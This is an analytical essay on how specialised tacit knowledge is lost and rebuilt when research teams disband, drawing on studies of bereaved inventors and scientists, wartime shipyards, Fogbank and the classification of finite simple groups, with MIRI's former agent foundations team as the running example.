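The sapphire measurements partly support both views. Perhaps the Russians could have measured the best thickness of grease and published it, but that would have taken far more work than a week's visit, during which they could show the Glasgow group the grease and a dozen other things nobody had thought to measure. So the economists may be right that cost explains why so much stays unwritten, and Collins may still be right that people have to meet. For a group that still works together, meeting often takes less effort than writing. Once the members have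 scattered, meeting becomes harder, and writing may become the better option just when nobody is paying them to do it.

If Cowan and colleagues are right, a funder could recover most of a disbanded group's knowledge by paying its former members to write it down, ideally within a few months, while they remember the details. If Collins is right, the funder would do better to pay newcomers to work beside the former members. An archivist who had read every document but never done the research would be a poor substitute for them, like the people who had all the details of the laser.

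A funder could compare written and in-person teaching by giving one group of newcomers everything the former members could write in six months, and another group six months in the same room with them. The results would be hard to judge, because the former members are the people best qualified to say whether a newcomer has learned to do agent foundations, and they would naturally favour newcomers who had come to think like them.

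## Measured losses when teams break up or members leave

Nobody has tested experimentally what is lost when a conceptual alignment group disbands, but economists have measured how much less researchers produce after losing a colleague. Teams often split up when their work is going badly, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. The best studies therefore look at collaborations that ended for outside reasons, such as a sudden death or a political purge, and compare the researchers left behind with similar researchers who lost nobody.

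### Inventors who lost a partner

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-specific capital and innovation*, combined US patent and tax records from 1996 to 2012. They identified 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger and matched each with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. They compared 14,150 co-inventors of those who died with 13,350 co-inventors of their living matches.

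Before the deaths, earnings and patents followed similar paths in the two groups. Eight years later, the surviving partners were earning about 4 percent less than they otherwise would have, or roughly $7,000 a year. Their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15 percent lower. The gap had grown gradually and showed no sign of closing.

Jaravel and colleagues attribute this mainly to the loss of team-specific capital, meaning skills, experience and knowledge that are useful only within a particular collaboration. For example, two inventors may have learned how to divide a problem between them, or when to take each other's doubts seriously.

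A death can also disrupt a company, but patenting rose slightly among people who had worked for the same employer as the dead inventor and never shared a patent with them. The surviving co-inventors' other collaborators had no measurable loss either. Most of the damage came from joint inventions that never happened. The surviving co-inventors' total patents fell by about 9 percent on average, but the patents they produced without the dead inventor fell by only about 3 percent.

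Survivors who lived near many inventors in their own specialty found new partners sooner, but they lost just as much as other survivors. If the losses arose only because good partners are hard to find, these survivors should have lost less. The loss also grew steadily with the time since the pair had first applied for a patent together. For pairs who had started four years earlier than average, it was about twice the average loss. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that partners build up most of this capital by working together. They add that comparisons between different kinds of pair are weaker evidence than their main result, since pairs who started early may differ in other ways. If they are right, a theory group that loses a member can't make up the loss by hiring someone equally clever, at least for several years.

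Most of these partnerships were limited. Half the surviving inventors had shared only one patent with the person who died, and on average they had applied for their last joint patent about six years before the death. People who have argued about the same definitions most weeks for years, as some of MIRI's theorists did, would presumably lose more if they stopped working together.

Survivors lost most when the partner who died had earned more than they did, and losing a partner who had earned less had no clear effect. A group's junior members may therefore lose most when it closes, though they also have the most time to build new partnerships.

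### Scientists who lost a source of ideas

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, had already used the same method on scientists. They studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research, at an average age of 57. They matched 5,064 of these scientists' co-authors, all faculty at US medical schools, with co-authors of eminent scientists who had not died. The bereaved co-authors' output, with each paper weighted by how often its journal is cited, fell by about 8 percent and did not recover. Excluding papers written with the scientist who died, it fell by about 5 percent.

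These co-authors differed from the inventors in what made the loss worse. Those who had written many papers with the star, or had done so recently, did not lose significantly more than occasional co-authors, and working at the same institution made no difference either. But Azoulay and colleagues estimate that the quarter of co-authors whose own work overlapped most with the star's lost about 17 percent of their output, while the rest lost between 6 and 7 percent, a difference that is only just statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers think the co-authors had lost a supply of ideas.

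Co-authors' losses were no larger when the star had sat on government grant panels or knew people who did, and the star's former trainees lost no more than other co-authors. These results suggest that the losses did not come from losing the star's help with grants and jobs, which is separate from the star's knowledge. Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that some stars had influenced journal editors.

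The two studies can be reconciled because patents record contributors more fully than papers do. US law requires a patent to name everyone who contributed to the invention, so a lost partner shows up mainly as lost joint patents, but a scientist can get a decisive idea from someone who isn't named on the paper. Agent foundations is more like science. Altair described checking ideas by talking to other researchers, and few of those conversations lead to a joint paper, so counting a former member's joint papers would miss most of that help.

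### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933, the new Nazi government passed a law expelling Jews and people it considered politically unreliable from the civil service, which employed most German professors. By the end of 1934, the law had driven out about 14 percent of Germany's university physicists, 13 percent of its chemists and 18 percent of its mathematicians. Some departments lost nobody, but Göttingen, one of the two leading centres of mathematics, lost 10 of its 17 mathematics professors.

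In *Peer Effects in Science*, an early version of a 2012 article, Waldinger (2009) used these differences between departments to study the scientists who kept their posts. The study covers physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. Scientists whose departments had lost colleagues went on publishing about as much as those whose departments had not. This was true even when Waldinger considered only the loss of colleagues in the same specialty, and also for mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who need no laboratory.

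Losing a co-author of average quality did reduce output, by about 13 percent for physicists and about 16.5 percent for chemists, but only if the two scientists had published together in the previous four years. Mathematicians wrote joint papers too rarely for Waldinger to test the effect on them.

This is some of the best evidence against the general claim that theorists publish more because they have good colleagues in their department, since it shows that they can lose brilliant ones without publishing less. It is less relevant to MIRI's team, because professors in the same department mostly pursued their own problems, while the members of a small theory group share one. Many German scientists also discussed their work by letter with colleagues at other universities, so the people they relied on may not have been in their department.

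The losses were much larger for students. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) applies the same method to 690 people who took doctorates in mathematics in Germany between the early 1920s and 1938. It measures each department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' work. When a department's quality fell by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much departments differed, its students became about 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertations in a leading journal and about 10 points less likely ever to become full professors. Among all the students, 24 percent published in a leading journal and 19 percent became full professors.

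Most of the dismissed professors left the country quickly and could hardly go on supervising. Established mathematicians who lost a colleague already knew how to choose a problem and when to abandon a proof, but students were still learning this. This fits Collins's finding that physicists mostly needed contact with someone who had already done the work. But a strong department also gives its students references from well-known professors and introductions to potential employers. Waldinger's estimates include the loss of these benefits as well as the loss of teaching, so they can't be used to determine how much of the damage came from lost teaching alone.

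In a later study of whole departments, *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the effects of the dismissals with those of the bombing of universities in the Second World War. Losing 10 percent of a department's human capital lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction lasted. Losing 10 percent of its physical capital lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. A department's output could fall even if the remaining scientists kept up their own, because it lost the dismissed scientists' work and struggled to find anyone as good. A theory group has almost no physical capital, so nearly everything it could lose is human capital, which the German departments failed to replace.

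### When everyone has to find another job

A company's bankruptcy resembles the end of a theory group more closely than a member's death does, because the inventors survive but have to work elsewhere. The closure of a single laboratory seems closer still, but it is hard to learn much from one case because nobody can tell what its members would have done had it stayed open.

In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye followed US inventors through corporate bankruptcies. Those who had relied on teamwork later produced fewer and less influential patents. But past collaborators often moved to a new employer together, and those who did became more productive. Moving together may not fully explain this gain, since employers were probably most eager to hire the best teams intact.

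MIRI's researchers left the institute on the same day, but mostly went separate ways. The people who tried to help them in 2024 mainly looked for a way to fund individuals. If inventors are any guide, paying two or three of the researchers to keep working together would have preserved more tacit knowledge than dividing the same money into separate grants. Demski and Eisenstat still discuss each other's ideas, so they have kept up some of their collaboration without a shared employer.

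### Newcomers after a star's death

The results so far concern people who knew the person who left. Some others in the field may do better afterwards. The physicist Max Planck observed that a new scientific truth usually wins because its opponents eventually die, not because they change their minds. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this on the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. It compared the narrow subfields where they had worked with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

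After a star's death, former collaborators published less in the subfield, while outsiders who had never worked with the star published about 8 percent more on average. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars had been editing journals or sitting on grant committees when they died, so they could rarely have shut anyone out. It seems more likely that outsiders had not wanted to challenge the leader of a subfield, or had thought there was little left to do there on the leader's terms. Outsiders were also slower to enter subfields where the star's former collaborators still controlled journals or funding.

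This is the strongest evidence that a field can benefit when a dominant group disbands. While a respected group is active, its framing of a problem can look like the only sensible one, and newcomers who prefer another have to justify their choice before they start. MIRI's framing held that position in agent foundations for about a decade. If the framing was poor, the team's end removed an obstacle. Even if it was good, researchers starting from other assumptions might find results that the team would have dismissed too early.

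The argument depends on outsiders being ready to enter the field. The life sciences have many thousands of researchers with salaries and laboratories who can move into a neighbouring subject when it looks promising. Agent foundations has few such researchers in neighbouring fields, and hardly anyone will pay them to switch. Thurston watched people leave the study of foliations while he was still at his peak, and no large group of newcomers replaced them.

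A subfield could also lose old knowledge while publishing more. Because the newcomers drew on different earlier work, fewer researchers might understand why the star had worked in a particular way. That matters little if the star's approach was wrong, but if it later turns out to be needed, the rise in publications will have hidden the loss.

### How fast unused skill fades

People can also lose knowledge simply by not using it. Economists have studied this in factories, where workers usually need fewer hours per unit as they gain experience. The simplest model of forgetting is

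K(t) = λK(t − 1) + q(t − 1)

where K(t) is the stock of useful experience at the start of month t, q(t − 1) is the number of units the factory built in the month before, and λ is the share of old experience that lasts from one month to the next. If λ is 1, nobody forgets anything and K is just the total built so far. If λ is below 1 and production stops, the stock after t months is λ<sup>t</sup> times what it was. With steady production it settles at q/(1 − λ), so a factory with a λ of 0.75 never has more than about four months' worth of experience, however long it has been open.

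Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) fitted a model of this kind to American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, in the Second World War. They estimated λ at about 0.75 a month, which means that about 3 percent of the stock would be left after a year without production. Lanier Benkard (2000) found much slower forgetting than this at Lockheed, where workers needed more hours to build each TriStar airliner after output fell in the mid-1970s. Peter Thompson (2007) studied the Liberty ships again and also found much slower forgetting.

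| Study | Product | Share kept each month | Share left after an idle year | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) | Liberty ships | 0.75 | 3% | 2.4 months |
| Benkard (2000) | TriStar airliners | 0.96 | 61% | 17 months |
| Thompson (2007) | Liberty ships | roughly 0.94 to 0.96 | roughly 50 to 60% | 11 to 17 months |

Two of these estimates come from the same wartime programme, so differences between ships and aircraft can't explain the whole gap. Economists infer forgetting when recent production predicts a factory's efficiency better than older production does, but other things can produce the same pattern. A yard that bought new cranes while increasing its output would look as if only its recent experience counted. Thompson had shown earlier that new equipment accounted for much of the shipyards' apparent learning. A change of product can also produce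 the pattern. Lockheed introduced a new version of the TriStar partway through production, and workers could apply only some of what they had learned on the old one.

The causes of forgetting are also unclear. Benkard thought layoffs and turnover were important at Lockheed, but Argote and colleagues found no sign that turnover explained the losses at the shipyards. A funder who rehires members of a closed group can recover some of the knowledge that was lost because they left, but rehiring them after several years will help less if the knowledge was lost because they stopped practising.

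Even the highest rate of forgetting does less damage than the 3 percent figure suggests, because output does not fall in proportion to lost experience. If doubling the stock of experience cuts the hours per ship by 20 percent, a common rule of thumb, a yard that had kept 3 percent of its experience would need about three times as many hours per ship, and one that had kept 61 percent would need about 17 percent more.

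There is no reason to expect theorists to forget at any of these rates. Someone who has understood Löb's theorem can reconstruct it years later, or look it up. Unwritten details, such as which variants of a definition the group tried in the spring and what went wrong with each, are more likely to fade in months. A member who keeps working on the same problems still uses much of that knowledge, while the situation of one who has changed careers, as Benson-Tilsen has, is closer to that of an idle shipyard.

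### How many people a skill needs

Some skills may disappear because too few people practise them, even if none of those people quits. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) proposed this to explain changes in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. Archaeologists had found that Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and eating fish over the following millennia. When Europeans arrived, the island's few thousand people had much simpler equipment than people on the mainland.

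In Henrich's model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most copies are worse than the original. The most common result falls short by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. The results also vary, with a spread of β, so a few lucky or gifted learners may do better than their model. The more people try, the better the best of them is likely to be. With the probability distribution that Henrich chose, the best of N learners beats the most common result by β(ln N + 0.577) on average. The highest level of skill therefore changes in each generation by

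β(ln N + 0.577) − α

and it holds steady when the population is

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

If α/β is 4, the critical size is about 31 people. A smaller group will gradually lose the skill, even though everyone tries to copy the best member. The critical size rises steeply with how hard the skill is to copy, from about 11 people when α/β is 3 to about 83 when it is 5.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted eight staff in agent foundations. By this formula, eight people could maintain a skill only if α/β were below about 2.7. Nobody has measured the ratio for research judgment, so the formula can't show whether eight is enough. It does suggest that better teaching may help more than recruitment, because lowering α/β from 4 to 3 has the same effect as nearly tripling the number of learners.

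Dwight Read (2006) rejected Henrich's explanation. He argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on their environment, including the length of the growing season, and on how often they move camp than on population size. Tasmanians may have made simple tools because those were all they needed. On that view, giving up a technique can be a sensible choice, much as a research group may drop a method it no longer needs. It is hard to tell such a choice from a loss of knowledge when the only evidence is that the tools changed or that a group stopped publishing on a topic.

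Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) criticised the wider family of models that link population to technology. In the societies that anthropologists have studied, children learn many skills from their parents rather than from the best practitioner in the whole population. If learners mostly copy whoever is nearest, a larger population gives much less protection against losing skills. Vaesen and colleagues also found that data on real hunter-gatherers mostly did not show the predicted link between population and complex tools. Henrich and other defenders replied that the models depend on how many people are in contact with one another, which a census of one community doesn't measure.

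The objection about parents is weaker for researchers, who do look for the best people to learn from. But researchers can also write, which creates another problem for the model. A reader can copy a published theorem with almost no loss, so a field needs hardly anyone to maintain its theorems. The skill of choosing which theorem to aim for is much harder to copy. A shrinking field would therefore keep its results but gradually lose the ability to add to them, which is roughly what Thurston described in foliations.

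### A scattered team that people can still question

Studies of colleagues' deaths, idle factories and isolated toolmakers are imperfect evidence of what is lost when a theory team disperses. After a closure, unlike a death, former colleagues can still answer questions, such as why MIRI's team dropped an approach, and can work together again if someone pays them to. In this respect, the studies of deaths should overstate what is lost when a group closes.

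In another respect, studies of deaths should understate the loss when a group disbands. The death of one member of a five-person team ends four of its ten working relationships, whereas dispersing the team puts all ten at risk. The bereaved inventors and scientists also mostly kept their jobs and salaries, while Demski spent much of 2024 looking for money. Nobody knows which of these differences has the larger effect, so the 15 percent fall in inventors' patents should not be used as a forecast for former theorists.

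Patents and papers are also a poor measure of what a group like MIRI's knew. If a former member still publishes two papers a year, the count stays the same even if nobody else remembers which definitions failed. If the group's ideas were wrong, a fall in output might not be a loss. In the life sciences, economists can partly correct for quality by counting citations, because thousands of other researchers decide what to cite. Citations are less useful for this in agent foundations, where most of the people who would cite the work are the former members and their students.

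The doctoral students in Waldinger's study may be the closest match to the people harmed most when a theory group closes. The dismissed professors were mostly still alive, and many went on to do excellent work abroad, but the students left behind could no longer learn from them. Distance is less of an obstacle now, since Demski can meet his mentees by video every week. The main thing former members lack is paid time to teach, and newcomers may not know whom to ask or what to ask about.

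It is also too early to measure much. The decline among the eminent scientists' co-authors took three to four years to become statistically clear, partly because it takes time to use up a colleague's last ideas. MIRI's team left in mid-2024, so any similar loss among its former members would barely show in their work by the end of 2026.

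## Attempts to rebuild lost knowledge in weapons design and mathematics

Some of the best-documented attempts to recover specialised knowledge that had been lost, or nearly lost, come from nuclear weapons programmes and pure mathematics. Some documents survived in every case, but the attempts differed in how many of the original experts could still help and in how people could tell whether the recovery had worked.

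### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that designing nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as the physics in textbooks. If all the designers stopped work and trained no successors, anyone who later wanted a weapon would have to reinvent much of that knowledge. Nuclear weapons would then have been uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense", contrary to the common view that this is impossible because the physics will always be in textbooks. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that a ban on nuclear tests could also erode the knowledge, presumably because new designers could no longer check their judgment against a real explosion.

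Historical evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the first American atomic bomb. The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave their work top priority, but they still took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had scientists who had worked on the original, but it took longer than the wartime project and ended up with a significantly different design.

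These delays reflect both missing skill and the work of producing plutonium. The Soviet Union had to produce it in a country devastated by war, and Britain also had to set up its own production. The four years are therefore an upper limit on how long the lack of skill delayed the Soviet designers. The British case suggests that a few returning experts can't bring back all the knowledge of a large project. Los Alamos had needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had not foreseen. Eugene Wigner had even advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy.

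MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American designers. By the 1990s the designers' laboratories had computer programs of up to a million lines for predicting how a weapon would behave, but the designers insisted that human judgment was still necessary. At most a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States, and the number was falling fast. They had an obvious reason to call themselves irreplaceable, since their laboratories had just lost their Cold War purpose, but better sources are hard to find because only they had used both the programs and the judgment.

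MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged limits to their argument. They did not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could make a crude device fairly quickly. A second inventor would also know from the start that such a device is possible. Uninvention would therefore delay redevelopment but not permanently prevent it.

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, revisited the argument in 2007 and looked at production as well as design. He treated tacit knowledge less as something in designers' heads and more as part of how the people who design weapons work with the people who make them. If that is right, a country could keep all its designers and still lose the ability to build what they design. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, also takes a broad view, describing lasting disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, skills, institutions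 and shared meanings. The loss of tacit knowledge is one part of that process.

### Remaking Fogbank

The United States had a production problem of this kind soon after MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote. Fogbank is a classified material used in some American warheads. The government made it in the 1980s, stopped in the early 1990s and then dismantled the factory, leaving only a small pilot plant. In 2000 the agency in charge of the warheads, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), began a programme to refurbish one type and needed more Fogbank. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the NNSA by then had few records of how to make the material, and almost everyone who had experience making it had retired or left.

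NNSA expected that staff would need time to relearn how to make Fogbank. It planned to open a new factory two years before full production and to have staff practise in the pilot plant in the meantime. But the factory opened about a year late, and work at the pilot plant stopped for a time because the money was spent elsewhere. NNSA had also considered an easier substitute in 2000, but dropped the idea because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The agency's own review of another warhead programme warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

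In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. An urgent effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year, to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of that, $22 million went to fixing production, and the rest paid for developing the substitute after all and keeping an assembly plant ready during the delay.

NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency wrote that any new factory for such a complex material would have had difficulties, but conceded that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. It had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008 and considered the new material at least as good as the old.

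GAO's job is to find fault and NNSA had a reputation to protect, so both had reasons to tell the story as they did. But GAO's own findings don't support blaming the whole delay on lost knowledge. It noted that the factory's late opening matched the programme's one-year delay almost exactly. Better management might have given the new staff enough time to relearn the process without outsiders noticing.

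The 2009 Los Alamos article "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained" explained that the original makers had depended on something in their process without knowing that it mattered, so even perfect records of what they thought they were doing would have left it out. Collins had found the same kind of unrecognised knowledge among laboratory scientists. The new staff had to find out why the old process worked, and they ended up understanding it better than the people who had invented it.

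NukeWatch, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, complains in *Curating the Stockpile* that people used the loss of Fogbank and of skilled staff to argue for designing new warheads, when NNSA only needed to put some effort into restarting production. People who want funding may exaggerate how much knowledge is about to disappear. Former members of a theory group have the same incentive, even if they are sincere.

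### A proof that readers could not follow

Mathematics can suffer such losses too. A proof is supposed to contain everything a qualified reader needs, but the one Michael Freedman completed in 1981 did not. Freedman proved that any four-dimensional manifold that is homotopy equivalent to a sphere is also homeomorphic to one, which settled the four-dimensional case of a question that goes back to Henri Poincaré in 1904. Two shapes are homeomorphic if their points can be paired so that nearby points stay nearby, which allows stretching and bending but not tearing. Homotopy equivalence is a looser relation.

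The hard part is separating two surfaces that cross inside such a space. Each crossing counts as +1 or −1 depending on its direction. If the total is zero, the crossings can be grouped into opposite pairs, and mathematicians try to slide the surfaces apart. In higher dimensions, they do this by finding a disc that spans each pair and pushing one surface across it. In four dimensions the disc may cross itself, and they can't simply nudge it to remove the crossing, because two-dimensional surfaces in four-dimensional space tend to meet at points, as lines do in a plane.

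In the 1970s Andrew Casson proposed repairing each of these crossings with another disc, which might also cross itself and need a further disc, and so on forever. Casson showed that the resulting infinite tower is loosely equivalent to an ordinary disc, but the proof needed the two to be homeomorphic. Freedman built almost all of both objects from the same pieces. He could not determine what was in the remaining gaps, but he proved that their contents did not affect whether the two objects were homeomorphic.

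According to Quanta Magazine's *New Math Book Rescues Landmark Topology Proof*, Freedman had worked on the proof for seven years and talked to almost nobody about it except an older colleague, Robert Edwards. In August 1981 he presented it to about ten leading mathematicians, who had received a 20-page handwritten outline. Edwards recalled that they found the talks "mind-boggling and incomprehensible". After two more days of talking with Freedman, Edwards became convinced that the proof worked and helped convince the others.

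The journal Freedman sent the proof to chose Edwards as its referee. Edwards was writing about a page of notes for each of the paper's 50 pages and had not finished when the editors pressed him for a verdict. He told them that the proof was correct but that he couldn't produce a proper report any time soon. They published it in 1982 more or less unchanged, with its typing errors. Experts therefore accepted the result largely because they had talked to Freedman or to someone who had, which later readers could not do.

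Freedman moved on to other work and stopped lecturing on the proof. A book that he and Frank Quinn published in 1990 was hardly easier, because it assumed background that almost nobody had. People could still learn the argument from someone who knew it, but those who tried to learn it from the written sources could not. Many mathematicians assumed the theorem and used it to prove others, and younger ones increasingly avoided the area. By Freedman's account, eventually nobody under 40 knew the proof.

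Peter Teichner, who had learned the proof from Freedman in the early 1990s, organised an attempt to save it. In 2013 Freedman lectured for a semester by video from California to about 50 young mathematicians whom Teichner had gathered at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn. People elsewhere watched too, including Arunima Ray, then a graduate student in Texas. Stefan Behrens led the effort to turn the lectures into notes. In 2016 Behrens, Mark Powell and others lectured from the notes and began filling in the missing details.

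*The Disc Embedding Theorem* appeared in July 2021, with twenty contributors and five editors, including Behrens, Powell and Ray. At almost 500 pages, the book is about ten times as long as Freedman's 1982 paper. Some of the extra pages cover open problems, but many fill in steps that Freedman had left out and explain methods from the 1940s and 1950s that few readers now learn. The contributors also corrected a handful of errors in the original arguments.

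This is the most encouraging of the cases, since a small number of volunteers recovered the knowledge and improved on it. Video was good enough for much of the teaching, although the editors also worked together for years afterwards. Freedman was still alive and glad to help, and Teichner already knew the proof well enough to see what needed explaining. The work was also clearly worth doing because so many other theorems depended on this one. The best evidence of success would be a student who learns the proof from the book without meeting any of its contributors. The editors hoped that a motivated undergraduate could do this in a semester.

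### The enormous theorem

One person could understand all of Freedman's proof, but the classification of finite simple groups is too large for that. A group is a set with a way of combining its elements, such as the hours on a clock under addition. Some groups contain smaller groups that mathematicians can factor out, such as the six even hours on a 12-hour clock. (In general, the smaller group N must satisfy gNg<sup>−1</sup> = N for every element g of the larger one.) A simple group contains no such group except itself and the group with one element. The seven days of the week form a simple group because 7 is prime. Mathematicians build all finite groups from simple ones, much as they build whole numbers from primes.

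The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups. Each belongs to one of three infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. More than 100 mathematicians worked on the proof over more than 30 years, and it fills between 300 and 500 papers. Its leading organiser, Daniel Gorenstein, announced that they had finished in February 1981.

Steingart (2012), in *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, argues that the mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups did much of the work face to face. They shared methods through conversation and teaching, and their printed proofs were a kind of shorthand for arguments that the experts already knew. From the 1980s on, the proof faced what Steingart, borrowing a word from MacKenzie and Spinardi, calls "uninvention". The papers were all still in libraries, but only a shrinking group of specialists knew where to find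 the proof's parts and how to fit them together.

In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (2021), the philosophers Habgood-Coote and Tanswell use Steingart's history to ask who knew the proof. They distinguish understanding a proof from knowing that its theorem is true, which a person can learn from a reliable expert. No one person understood the whole classification proof. Gorenstein knew the overall plan better than anyone, but admitted that he couldn't follow one important paper and added, "Neither could the referee." Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that only the community knew the proof, because its members understood different parts and a few knew how the parts fitted together.

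Knowledge spread across a group can disappear without anyone noticing, since each surviving expert still knows as much as before. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell allow that by 2004 there may already have been parts of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups that no living group theorist understood. Similarly, after a theory team disbands, each former member might be able to explain their own results while nobody remembers why the team wanted all of those results together.

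The group theorists also knew that their papers contained many mistakes. They called these "local errors" and trusted that experts could correct them with known methods. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call this property of a proof "fixability". It depends on which experts are alive, so a proof can stop being fixable even if its text stays the same. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell also see a weakness in the idea, because nobody has drawn a clear line between a local error and a serious one.

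The proof of the classification of finite simple groups had at least one serious gap. In 1981, the part covering a class called quasithin groups rested on a faulty, unpublished treatment. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004, with a work of more than 1,000 pages. Thomas Hales's *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) quotes the mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre, who had argued for years with group theorists who called the classification a theorem before anyone had proved it.

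Many group theorists had reasoned that, with so many people working on the problem from so many directions, someone would have noticed a serious error. This argument has some force in a large, active field, although the quasithin gap stayed open for more than two decades even there. It has very little force in a field of about eight people, where the lack of known flaws in one of MIRI's framings may only mean that nobody has looked for them.

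### Rewriting the classification

As early as 1983, Gorenstein warned that without a coherent account the proof might become "lost to the living world of mathematics". By then he and Richard Lyons, soon joined by Ronald Solomon, had begun writing the second-generation proof. Solomon told Thomas (2015), in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, that they wanted to put the complete argument roughly in one place where people could use it. They also used newer ideas to shorten and improve parts of it.

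The rewriting has taken longer than the original burst of work. The first volume came out in 1994, two years after Gorenstein's death, and estimated the total at 3,000 to 4,000 pages. By 2015 Solomon expected ten volumes and 6,000 to 7,000 pages. The tenth volume appeared in 2023, but the series was still incomplete. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are using AI to turn parts of the classification into machine-checked code. In *FormaTheoria*, they wrote in August 2026 that the rewriting was continuing, and that Solomon and Koichiro Harada had to fill in another case that the first proof left out.

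Habgood-Coote and Tanswell think the new volumes do more than tidy up the proof. The volumes' authors can print the "well-known" theorems that Aschbacher said nobody had ever written down, while someone still remembers them, and can check the claim that the remaining errors are local. The work might even be slow because they keep finding errors that aren't local. But experts can't put all their skill with the methods into print, so the project also needs successors. In 2015 Scientific American described Inna Capdeboscq, then 44, as one of the few younger researchers to have studied the proof in depth. She became a co-author of the ninth and tenth volumes.

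Smith, who helped close the quasithin gap, explained in 2015 why the work was urgent: "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." Historians have since joined the effort. In EMS Magazine (2026), Remmert and Waldecker report that they have interviewed many contributors and begun to collect their personal papers. In *Report on a Talk on the Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, Schievelbusch describes using letters, interviews and publications to map the contacts among twenty of the central mathematicians. A later reader could use such a map to find whose papers to search for a missing argument, but not to repair the argument.

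### What made recovery possible

| Case | What survived on paper | Were experts available? | How could people check success? | How long did recovery take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet copy of the first American bomb design | A sketch, measurements and a detailed description | Alive, but nearly all out of reach in the United States and Britain | A test explosion | Four years, including the time to produce plutonium |
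| Fogbank | Few records of how to make it | Almost all had retired or left | Tests of the material against set requirements | About eight years from the start of the programme; NNSA had allowed two for relearning |
| Freedman's proof | A 50-page outline and a book that few could read | Freedman and a few others | Mathematicians could check every step | Eight years from the lectures to the book |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Hundreds of papers, with errors and gaps | Many, but ageing, and some had died | Specialists could check each part, but no individual could check the whole | More than 40 years so far |
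| MIRI's agent foundations team | Papers, forum posts and some recordings | Mostly available, but working separately | Anyone qualified can check the theorems; the team's judgment has no agreed test | Unknown |

The times in the last column are not directly comparable because the tasks differed so much in size, but they suggest that recovery takes years even when the people involved are skilled and well motivated. The cases are also a biased sample. Historians write about Freedman's proof because somebody cared enough to save it. The usual outcome is probably worse than these cases suggest, since nobody writes about a proof that everyone forgot.

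Written records helped less than one might expect. The Soviet designers had a good description and still needed years of work, while the group theorists had thousands of pages and were still in danger of losing the proof. Having experts available mattered more in the mathematical cases, though a new team can sometimes manage with very few, as the Fogbank team did. That team had money, a plant to experiment in and clear requirements to test the material against, so it could keep trying until something worked.

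The rebuilders often improved on the original. The new Fogbank staff understood their process better, the mathematicians who rebuilt Freedman's proof corrected errors in it, and the second-generation authors found shorter arguments. A new group that had to rederive MIRI's framings might likewise drop some bad assumptions. But the people in these cases could see that they had made an improvement, whereas a new theory group might replace a good framing with a worse one and think it was better.

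### What a theory group shares with these cases

MIRI's position resembles that of the government that closed the Fogbank factory. According to NNSA, the government decided to stop production before anyone had planned the programme that later needed the material. MIRI gave up its agent foundations team, and may want the theory again if governments halt AI development. A government can pay to restart a factory when it needs one, but it is less clear who would pay to restart agent foundations, or whether they would know that there had been work worth resuming.

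The team is closer to Freedman's case in 2013 in the age and number of its experts. Its members are mostly still working, and a semester of video lectures would cost little. However, the people who rebuilt knowledge of Freedman's proof knew exactly what they wanted to learn, because the theorem had a definite statement and other mathematicians relied on it every day. Hardly anyone's work depends on knowing why MIRI rejected a particular account of trust between agents. There may also be nobody like Teichner, who learned from Freedman and then had the standing to gather 50 students.

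The MIRI team's knowledge, like the group theorists', is spread among several people and many scattered texts. But the classification of finite simple groups has a final statement that could turn out to be false, and finding a twenty-seventh sporadic group would show that the proof had failed. No discovery would show as plainly that MIRI had framed the problem of trusting a successor in the wrong way. Bomb designers had an even more direct test than the group theorists, because they could detonate a device and see whether it worked.

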